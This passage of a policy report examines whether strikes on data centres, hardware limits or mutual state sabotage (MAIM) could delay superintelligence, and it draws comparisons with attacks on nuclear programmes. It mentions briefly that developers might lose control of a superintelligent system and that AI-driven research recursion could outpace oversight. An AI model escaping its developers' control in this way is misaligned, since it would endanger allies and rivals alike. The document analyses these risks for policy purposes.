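The attacked government might also take control of the remaining chips and give them to its leading developer. In the model, that developer receives 90% of the country's surviving compute and 90% of all later additions. It uses all of this for research and development, whereas before the strike 37% of its compute went to serving customers. If the government does this in the same month as a medium strike, the takeover nearly cancels the delay.

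A rough calculation suggests that the United States could lose 91% of its AI chips and still give OpenAI about as much computing power for research and development as the company had at the end of 2025. OpenAI then used 10% to 15% of the world's running AI chips, according to Epoch AI. If its share was 12% and the United States held 72% of the world total, OpenAI had about a sixth of American compute. Roughly half of that, or a twelfth (8.3%) of the national total, went to research and development. If the United States lost 91% of its chips and gave OpenAI 90% of the rest for research, OpenAI would have 0.9 × 9% = 8.1% of the original national total.

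After a smaller loss, the leading developer could end up with more compute than if nobody had attacked. For example, a blockade that cut off new chips might frighten a government into pooling the chips it already had, which the researcher calls involuntary industrial policy.

Pooling may achieve less in practice. The chips belong to many companies, come in several incompatible designs and are far apart, so moving research onto them would probably take longer than a month. Other users would lose the services that now run on them, including online advertising and much of cloud computing, and the owners would object.

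The reserve may also shrink. Epoch AI illustrates this with two leading developers that hold 20% of the world's compute and whose compute grows a third faster than the world's. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If the leading developer used 40% of its country's compute, and half of that for research, pooling would fully make up for a loss of no more than 78%. Pooling therefore helps most while much of the world's AI hardware is used for something other than frontier research.

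### Would companies keep building?

In the model, the attacked country keeps racing and completes its planned data centres on schedule, so the estimated delays are short. If the country slowed down, whether from caution or as part of a settlement, AI would arrive later, but much of that delay would come from a political decision rather than the physical damage.

The researcher also expects strikes to scare off private funding and insurance for new data centres, and suggests that governments might pay instead. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output, and notes that this spending already takes up most of the biggest cloud companies' operating profits. It may not keep growing rapidly after 2026, even in peacetime.

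With a doubling time of nine months, the world currently adds about 7.7% of its stock each month. If investors held their spending steady, additions would stay near that amount, and by the recovery formula, replacing a 90% loss would take about 12 months instead of 8.3. If they cut spending by half, it would take about 23 months. Better chips would shorten both times, since the computing power a dollar buys has risen about 30% a year. In either case, the stock would never catch up with its original schedule without the growth needed to close the gap.

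A small loss becomes serious in this way only if it reduces confidence very sharply. After a 5% loss and a halving of investment, the world's compute would return to its old level in about 40 days. But the missing investment would then reduce compute by far more than the attack itself had. To argue that limited damage could hold AI back for years, one would have to explain why investors would stay away that long.

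A small test of hardware loss came in March 2026, during the war in the Gulf, when Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Cloud services in the region failed, and so did some of the banking and payment services that relied on them. Amazon warned that recovery would be prolonged and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

AI companies kept expanding elsewhere after the damage to the Gulf sites. In April, Anthropic signed agreements with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of additional computing capacity, according to Epoch AI. This is weak evidence about the effects of a large loss, because the Gulf sites mainly served ordinary cloud customers and frontier developers had most of their chips in the United States. It does show that a damaged site can take a long time to repair without slowing the industry. Investors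 might react very differently to attacks on American soil.

### If AI speeds up its own research

The model's conclusion that strikes can only delay superintelligence depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves AI. Better systems find better algorithms, which let the remaining chips produce still better systems. Once this loop is well under way, a country can reach superintelligence with far fewer chips than it would have needed a few years earlier. This is why, in the model, even losing both chip production and existing chips to an attack in the final year delays superintelligence by no more than three years.

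If AI contributes little to its own improvement, lost chips would be harder to make up for, and a long loss of production could delay superintelligence by more than five years. But superintelligence would also be further away to begin with, so the world would have more time to rebuild its factories. The effect of an early loss of existing chips would still fade, because the stock of chips would keep growing even without feedback from AI research.

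The delays could also be shorter than estimated, if algorithms improve with less experimentation than the researcher assumes. The estimate of one to five years combines several uncertain forecasts, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The ranking of the scenarios is more reliable. Destroying existing chips once causes the least delay, cutting off production causes more, and only destruction that continues for years comes close to a lasting slowdown.

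## Would AI keep improving without new chips?

AI would probably keep improving for years after the last new chip, because developers also learn to get more out of the chips they have. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 was one of the most capable language models. In 2025, the company released gpt-oss-20b, a small model that took about the same amount of training compute and does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five each year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that matching GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, took 700 times less training in 2026 than in 2019, or about 2.5 times less each year.

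Some of the gain comes from better algorithms, such as new model designs or better ways of adjusting a model's weights. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain comes from better training data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and text that other models write for training. They also use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. Training models to reason, as OpenAI did with o1, raised scores on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as using ten times more training compute would, though each answer then takes more compute to produce.

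### What nobody can take back

Once researchers publish a method, any developer can use it, whatever happens to the hardware. The same is true of open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Thirteen H100s have enough memory to hold a terabyte of weights.

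People who download a model can also train it further or have it write training data for a new one, so each release gives later developers a better starting point. If a released model turned out to be dangerous, a government could order websites to remove it but could not find every copy people had already saved.

Barnett thinks that even an unreleased model would be hard to get rid of. During training, developers keep copies of the weights on many chips and save many intermediate versions. Nobody yet knows how a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A limit on hardware might therefore delay the next model, but it would leave existing ones in use.

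### How fast efficiency has grown

Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency run from about 3-fold to about 60-fold, largely because researchers have measured different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the lowest of the main estimates. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of weights and the amount of text used to train it. They then let each weight and each piece of text count for more as the years passed, and used 231 models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how much more. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of text, so the two gains multiply. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that they estimated the compute needed for the same performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which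 is a gain of a little under threefold a year.

This estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any one time. Ho has since written in Epoch AI's newsletter that this assumption is clearly false, and that correcting it might lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, C, and related it to training compute, F:

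C = k log F + b.

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained each family with one recipe at several sizes, so differences within a family should come from compute alone. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This factor depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only twelve models. The factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 50.

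In the equation, if training compute (F) stays fixed, only b can raise capability, by an estimated 0.3 units a year. The actual frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A developer whose training runs never grew would still gain 0.55 units in a little under two years.

The highest estimate is for the fall in compute needed to match an existing level of capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tracked the smallest amount of compute that had reached each level between 2023 and 2025. This minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median level and almost 60-fold a year on a weighted average. For example, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B seven and a half months after its larger model Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model was more capable and took about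 a tenth of the training compute.

Matching a level of AI capability is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know it can be done and can often train on the first developer's output. They may also tune their models to the tests. Commenters on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its method was unreliable, since the results for individual levels ranged from twofold a year to 30,000-fold. The researcher's overall guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level falls 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One of the critics nevertheless forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, which is not far from that guess.

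Other figures are mostly near the low end. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. Ho's best guess for all stages of training together is tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but he calls the evidence for it shoddy.

To see what these rates mean for a fixed stock of chips, suppose a developer has 1,000 H100s and can't get any more. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, the chips perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. Suppose training a model with some capability now takes a hundred times as many operations. The developer could run the chips for 27 years, or wait for better methods and then train for 100 days. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the wait is log(100) / log(g) years.

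| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Wait for a hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Frontier models, 2025 estimate | 6 | 2.6 years |
| All training, best guess | 10 | 2.0 years |
| Catching up with an existing model | 16 to 60 | 1.1 to 1.7 years |

The bottom row applies only if another developer has already reached the capability. If hardware were limited everywhere, there might be no better model to learn from.

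### Do better methods need more chips?

All of these estimates come from years when the number of chips grew very quickly. If researchers needed those extra chips to find better methods or to benefit from those methods, progress would slow once the supply of new chips stopped.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that AI would keep improving without new chips. Earlier work had estimated the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold, and the team tried to account for it one innovation at a time. They took a small modern model, replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested made only a 7.9-fold difference together, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted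 by multiplying the separate results.

Most of the remaining gain seems to appear only in large training runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced the older LSTM after 2017. Its advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the researchers set higher performance targets. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and the amount of training text adds another 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

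Such gains would mostly stop if training runs stopped growing. On the same extrapolation, a series of ever larger modern models appears to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but no more efficient when compared with ordinary Transformers. The apparent progress comes entirely from larger runs, without any new inventions.

This is suggestive, but the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the LSTM results have to be extrapolated about 100,000-fold in compute. The experiments also leave out the later stages of training and any improvement in data. Epoch AI points out that models recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than larger runs do.

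*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Below the frontier, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. The analysis leaves out models trained to reason, so it may miss some of the most important recent progress, but its results fit the view that better methods help followers more than leaders.

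A method that helps only at large scale may still take little compute to discover. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used in the papers that introduced them. The experiments in the Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight chips, and a single H100 could repeat them all in about half a day. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, although some needed many chips for a short test.

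Barnett then asked how many of these innovations researchers could have made under a strict limit on compute. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap on total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2. He concludes that compute caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Developing these innovations took more compute than estimated, because papers rarely report failed experiments and often leave full-scale tests to later work. The compute required is also rising, by about 2.5-fold a year for innovations that need a significant amount. If that continues, the median for such innovations will be about 10²⁴ operations in 2028. A large company could still manage this with the chips it already has. The roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents that OpenAI was using for research and development at the end of 2025 could perform 10²⁴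 operations in about 20 minutes. Freezing compute at today's level would therefore still allow a great many experiments, and only a very deep cut would bring large companies near the limits that Barnett considered.

### If AI systems do the research

Compute could become more of an obstacle as AI systems take over research, because they might produce ideas much faster than the chips could test them. But they might need fewer experiments if they became better at choosing which ones to run. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far research labour can replace experiments, using changes in the relative price of the two. Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive.

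Cunningham and colleagues also estimate that for AI progress to speed up by itself, without more chips or human staff, each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the arrival of coding agents (AI systems that write and test software), the figure has been about 9%, though it seems to be rising. Both numbers are very uncertain. Ho leans towards thinking that a lack of compute would prevent an explosive acceleration, but he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in one year once AI research is automated.

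If AI systems contributed little, a freeze could slow research considerably. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes a calculation in which compute makes up about two thirds of research spending and grows 3.7-fold a year. The remaining third, presumably staff, grows about 2.3-fold. In natural logarithms, total research effort then grows at

0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

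a year. If compute stopped growing, only the second term would remain, and the rate would fall to 0.28, about a quarter of what it was. Suppose that in the long run efficiency grows in proportion to this rate, as it does in the model that Cunningham and colleagues use. A threefold yearly gain would then gradually fall to about 1.3-fold, and a tenfold gain to about 1.75-fold. Even this assumes that companies would keep hiring researchers at the same pace with no new chips for them to use.

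### Chinese AI under export controls

China is the closest thing to a real test of whether AI can keep improving with limited hardware. In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips there, and has since tightened and loosened the rules several times. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

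DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia made these chips, a weaker version of the H100, for the Chinese market and could legally sell them there until October 2023. DeepSeek also improved its methods. It developed five of the 17 innovations that Barnett listed for V3, though this count may overstate its share because developers tend to cite their own work. Epoch AI finds it less surprising that R1 caught up with o1 so quickly, given how fast methods improve, especially if DeepSeek distilled existing models.

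China's supply of chips kept growing under the controls. Chinese companies bought large numbers legally, and smuggling supplied perhaps a third of the country's compute. They also rented chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips.

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. China had about a seventh as much compute as the United States, so it seems to have made up for a large shortage fairly quickly.

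If Chinese training runs had a seventh of the compute of American ones and did not grow, better methods would have to raise efficiency about 28-fold a year to match an American model seven months later. If their compute grew 3.3-fold a year, as Epoch AI earlier estimated for the world's stock of chips, the required rise would be about 8.5-fold a year. MIRI's overall guess of 20-fold for catching up lies between these two results, but this is only a rough check, because a country's share of chips is a poor guide to the size of its largest training runs.

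Barnett expects export controls to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already have enough hardware to run the experiments. The Chinese case supports him, but it is much weaker evidence about the effects of a worldwide limit on hardware. Chinese developers could study American models that used far more compute, and their own supply of compute kept growing. Without those models to study, they would have had to make the same advances themselves.

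### How long could a limit on hardware hold?

If all chip production stopped but existing chips kept running, efficiency might eventually grow by only 1.3-fold a year. This assumes that most efficiency gains depend on growing compute and that AI systems do little to make up for the lost growth. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about nine years and a hundredfold gain about 18. Progress would probably be faster at first and slow gradually, because researchers would still have unused ideas.

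If the recent pace of tenfold a year continued, the same gains would take one and two years. They could come even sooner if AI systems took over most of the research. Nobody knows how large a gain superintelligence would require, so these figures are not forecasts of when it would arrive.

Destroying 90% of the chips would reduce effective compute tenfold. Even if nobody replaced them, better methods would make up for the loss in about two years if they raised efficiency threefold a year, or in one year if they raised it tenfold. Developers trying only to match models that already existed might need about nine months, at MIRI's overall guess of 20-fold a year. These estimates don't account for any slowdown in research caused by losing the chips, but the 2026 model of military strikes does.

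Better methods would also make a limit harder to enforce, because training a dangerous model would take fewer chips. If a training run takes 100,000 chips today, a tenfold yearly gain would cut that to 1,000 in two years and 100 in three. A government would then have to find much smaller groups of chips, including smuggled ones with no sales records. Barnett warns that a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough. He thinks governments that wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as hardware.

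## Could states hold AI back by attacking each other's projects?

States could probably delay each other's AI projects by attacking them, but they would struggle to stop a determined rival. The threat of an attack might achieve more than the attack itself. If every government expected its rivals to wreck any attempt to reach superintelligence first, perhaps none would try.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a policy along these lines in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They called the policy mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering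 a nuclear attack, so neither dared to launch one.

### The argument for MAIM

The only state with superintelligence might develop new weapons so quickly that nobody could resist it. It might even overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that promises to use the technology peacefully would not reassure those rivals. The developers might also lose control of the system, which would endanger allies and enemies alike. Other states therefore have strong reasons to intervene before anyone builds superintelligence.

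States also have the means to attack each other's AI projects, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury and most AI companies have poor security. A government that tries to get ahead has to expect its rivals to try to disable its project through covert sabotage, a cyberattack or military force. If it believes they will succeed, it has little to gain from racing and may as well hold back or negotiate.

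In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on a threat to strike first, because it may be too late once a rival has superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to last for some years, until states can replace it with an arrangement they can verify.

### A prediction and a recommendation

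Hendrycks and colleagues predict that states will sabotage any rival that makes a bid for dominance through AI, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They recommend that governments make the threat of sabotage more orderly by telling each other what would provoke them, starting with mild measures, accepting inspections and leaving their own projects open to disruption. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an article in TIME, says that MAIM will probably "become the default regime" and that the United States must prepare for it.

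The prediction that states would attack each other's projects could come true without the benefits. The attacks might start a war, or states might sabotage each other for years while both kept developing AI. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that rational states would inevitably escalate without cooperative measures. Evidence that governments would attack therefore doesn't by itself show that anyone should encourage them to.

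The prediction is also open to doubt because it assumes that superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to make a nuclear power safe to attack. The attacker would have to disable nearly all its enemy's weapons at once, with a plan it could never test in realistic conditions. The defender could respond with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from any network. If Fearon is right, a state with nuclear weapons has less to fear from losing the AI race.

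Karl Mueller of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless could attack anyway.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that one country would get far enough ahead. When they wrote, China was about six months behind the United States and could probably steal a finished model. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI systems did all the research on their successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. The disagreement depends on how much AI can speed up its own improvement, which nobody has settled.

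### Could a state see how close its rival was?

A state can't time its attack well unless it knows how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states often won't know this. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms, which are much harder to observe. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had probably been watching Chinese AI for about ten years.

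Misjudging a rival's AI project could be disastrous in either direction. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and do nothing while China pulled ahead. A government that considers the second error fatal has a reason to attack on weak evidence, and its rival, realizing this, may attack first.

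Arnold thinks China can spy on American companies more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, because the Chinese state watches its own population and companies far more closely. Spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help a government decide when to attack. They propose inspections, which states would accept under threat of sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) calls this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when its threat applies but can't get them without a believable threat. It could try to get inspections by threatening something other than the AI project, but other states would resist such blackmail and might cheat on whatever they conceded.

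Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the 2025 collection, considers the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI more dangerous than its arrival, so she suggests that a faster, more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, disagrees in the same volume because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. Competition may also make them less open, in which case speeding up the race would not make it more transparent.

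### What would trigger an attack?

The clearest trigger that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest is an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. But each new model takes over only a little more of the research, and no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack.

Waiting for full automation would also leave very little time to act. MIRI says a recursion could finish before a rival noticed and responded. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

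An earlier trigger would give more warning but would be harder to define. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model more capable after training it. A model that is better at programming is usually also better at AI research, so a ban on dangerous progress would also cover much ordinary progress. MIRI would put the trigger much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Foreign governments could observe either more easily, but some of the benefits of AI would arrive later.

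Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can work without a precise trigger. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has brought down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas even a company's own staff might disagree about when AI had taken over their research.

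### Would anyone dare to attack?

An attack on a nuclear power's AI industry could start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear policy review of 2018 left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, and a missile strike on a data centre would be a much greater provocation. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. The United States could encourage that choice by threatening massive retaliation for an attack.

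Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics are judging MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state disrupts a threatening project before it suffers any attack. The victim also doesn't have to know who did it, because a company that expects somebody to ruin its training run has a reason to be careful.

This answers only half of the criticism. MAIM may not need retaliation to work, but fear of retaliation could stop a state from carrying out its threat. Secrecy would help the attacker, since a victim can't easily punish an attack it can't trace. But the attacks that are easiest to deny are also likely to be smaller, and may do too little damage to matter.

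Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with mild disruption and escalate only if the rival carries on. The early steps would show that the threat was serious and leave time for talks, but they would also warn the target and give it time to protect itself.

### Protecting and dispersing AI projects

A government that feared sabotage could improve its companies' security, spread their chips over more sites or build data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think these measures would take so much time and money that the country would fall behind in the race. Rivals would also see heavy protection as a sign that the country had no intention of negotiating.

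Protecting AI projects could make the situation more dangerous, even if the protection worked only partly. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rival states could threaten them only with missile strikes. A rival would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting an open conflict.

For this reason, MAIM's supporters want governments to keep their AI projects vulnerable. One defender, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, suggested that states might agree to keep their chips in a few places and disclose what they were doing. A state could also threaten to attack any large underground data centre while its rival was still building it. The same defender conceded that a country could undermine MAIM by dispersing its chips, hiding its progress or threatening all-out retaliation.

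A government would probably be reluctant to leave its most valuable industry exposed to its main rival. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on developments that stabilised the Cold War. Missiles on submarines, for example, could survive a surprise attack, so neither superpower had to fire early for fear of losing them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also favours resilience, combined with restraint on both sides, over threats of preventive war. Resilience might make war less likely, but it would not slow AI.

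### Delay and denial

A state can deter a rival's project by denial, convincing the rival that the project will fail, or by punishment, convincing it that the punishment for succeeding would outweigh the benefits. MAIM begins as deterrence by denial, so it works only if sabotage can reliably stop a project.

The evidence suggests that sabotage would slow an AI project down but not stop it. In the 2026 model of military strikes, even very large attacks cause a delay of roughly one to five years. In war games described by MIRI, American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either. The games were repeated only a few times, but their results fit the model's.

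Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project to avoid an attack as it would from the attack. It therefore has little reason to give up, unless the attack would damage more than the project.

A simple calculation shows how high the chance of failure would have to be. Suppose a government values reaching superintelligence first at ten times what it would lose if a rival wrecked its project, and values holding back at zero. If sabotage stops the project with probability p, racing is worth on average

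10 × (1 − p) − p.

This is positive until p reaches 10/11, or about 91%. A cautious government would give up at a lower probability, and a government that thought its survival was at stake might race even above 91%. Sabotage that usually causes only a delay is unlikely to raise p that high. The attacker would then have to add punishment, such as attacks on targets unconnected with AI, which would increase the danger of war.

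Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. It might also avoid fully automating research if it knew this would provoke the most severe response. These benefits are real, but they only slow the race, and their value depends on what governments do with the extra time.

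An attack could make that time harder to use. The researcher who built the strike model expects the attacked country to put its AI projects under military control and concentrate on AI that could defeat the new threat. Work on safety would probably suffer. Early attacks cause the longest delays, but they come when a government has the least evidence that the danger is real.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

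Nobody has reported a military attack by one state on another's frontier AI project. (The drones that damaged Amazon's data centres in the Gulf hit ordinary cloud services.) The closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes.

In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann studied the known attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, from the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway to Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor. They found that some attacks had delayed the target's nuclear programme. But they thought that states were unlikely to be able to repeat the successful attacks, and that an attack could make the target more determined to get a bomb in the long term. The study can't give a reliable success rate, because so few countries were attacked and several of them were at war at the time.

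The best-known case is Israel's bombing of Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. The raid destroyed the reactor, and Iraq never replaced it. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists to study the raid's effects. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make nuclear weapons without a firm decision to build them. The reactor was poorly suited to a weapons programme, and French staff and international inspectors would have made it hard to divert plutonium. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme with much more political support. Iraq switched to enriching uranium, which it could do at sites that foreigners didn't know about.

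Braut-Hegghammer finds that Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon by 1991, and concludes that a preventive attack can make a country more dangerous in the long run. Defenders of Israel's raid can answer that Iraq still had no bomb ten years after it, and that without it Iraq might have found a way to use the reactor. Nobody can observe what Iraq would have done without the raid, but her evidence on the change in Iraqi policy is strong.

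The Gulf War of 1991 showed how much an attacker can miss. Just before the bombing began, the American target list contained two nuclear sites, according to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993). After the war, United Nations inspectors uncovered more than twenty. The inspectors did far more than the bombing to end the programme, but they could do so only because Iraq had lost the war and had to let them in.

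Syria did not rebuild the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. The project had depended heavily on North Korean help, and civil war broke out in Syria four years later. A single attack seems more likely to succeed against a country that can't easily replace what it loses.

Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, reached Iran's enrichment machines around 2009. MIRI notes that it probably damaged only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. Iran replaced the damaged machines within months and went on enriching uranium.

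In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program differed widely. A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. The Pentagon's spokesman said in July that it was one to two years, and probably closer to two. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months.

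Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for roughly ten weapons after further enrichment. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency soon afterwards. The attacks destroyed a lot of equipment but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in late February 2026, so nobody can measure how long the damage from 2025 alone would have lasted.

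### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear programmes and frontier AI both depend on scarce equipment from a few suppliers. In both, specialists keep their knowledge after the equipment is destroyed. An attack could also persuade a government that it needs the technology more than it had thought, as the raid on Osirak did in Iraq. AI may be easier to attack in one respect, because today's largest data centres are much easier to spot than Iraq's hidden workshops were.

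However, the balance of power would be very different under MAIM. Almost every attack on a nuclear programme has been against a country without nuclear weapons. An exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's Dimona reactor and missed. MAIM would require China to threaten the United States, or the reverse, and each could destroy the other's cities. The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, but neither did.

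Commercial demand would help an AI industry recover from an attack. Iraq's weapons programme earned no money, and only the government had a reason to rebuild it. AI companies have paying customers, and even without a government decision to rebuild, the chips they already planned to buy would replace much of what they lost. An attack would also hurt foreign customers, possibly including the attacker's own trading partners.

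Private ownership complicates threats of attack. Saddam Hussein could start or stop Iraq's programme with an order, but in the United States several competing companies run the frontier projects. A foreign threat therefore works only if it deters the companies directly or persuades the US government to restrain them. MIRI suggests that the government might instead let them continue, for fear that any interference would end the country's chance of winning.

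The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that software can be copied. A bomb needs many kilograms of enriched uranium, and a country that loses its stock has to enrich more. Copies of a finished model would survive the loss of the data centre that trained it. An attacker would therefore have to act before training was complete, when it was least sure what the model could do.

Because models can be copied, a state that has fallen behind could also try to steal the leading model instead of using force. The defender who replied to Wildeford and Delaney counts this as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between rivals. But theft would not slow AI down, and two governments would then have a dangerous model instead of one.

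## What became of earlier attempts to stop a technology?

People who tried to stop a technology by breaking machines have mostly failed, although English farm labourers may have kept threshing machines out of some districts for a decade or more. Agreements have a better record. Scientists halted some genetic experiments in 1974, and governments have phased out nearly all the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The limits that lasted mostly covered things that few people could make or that buyers could replace.

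### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816. They took their name from Ned Ludd, who supposedly smashed knitting machines in Leicester in 1779. Many of them had nothing against machines, although people now call anyone who dislikes new technology a Luddite.

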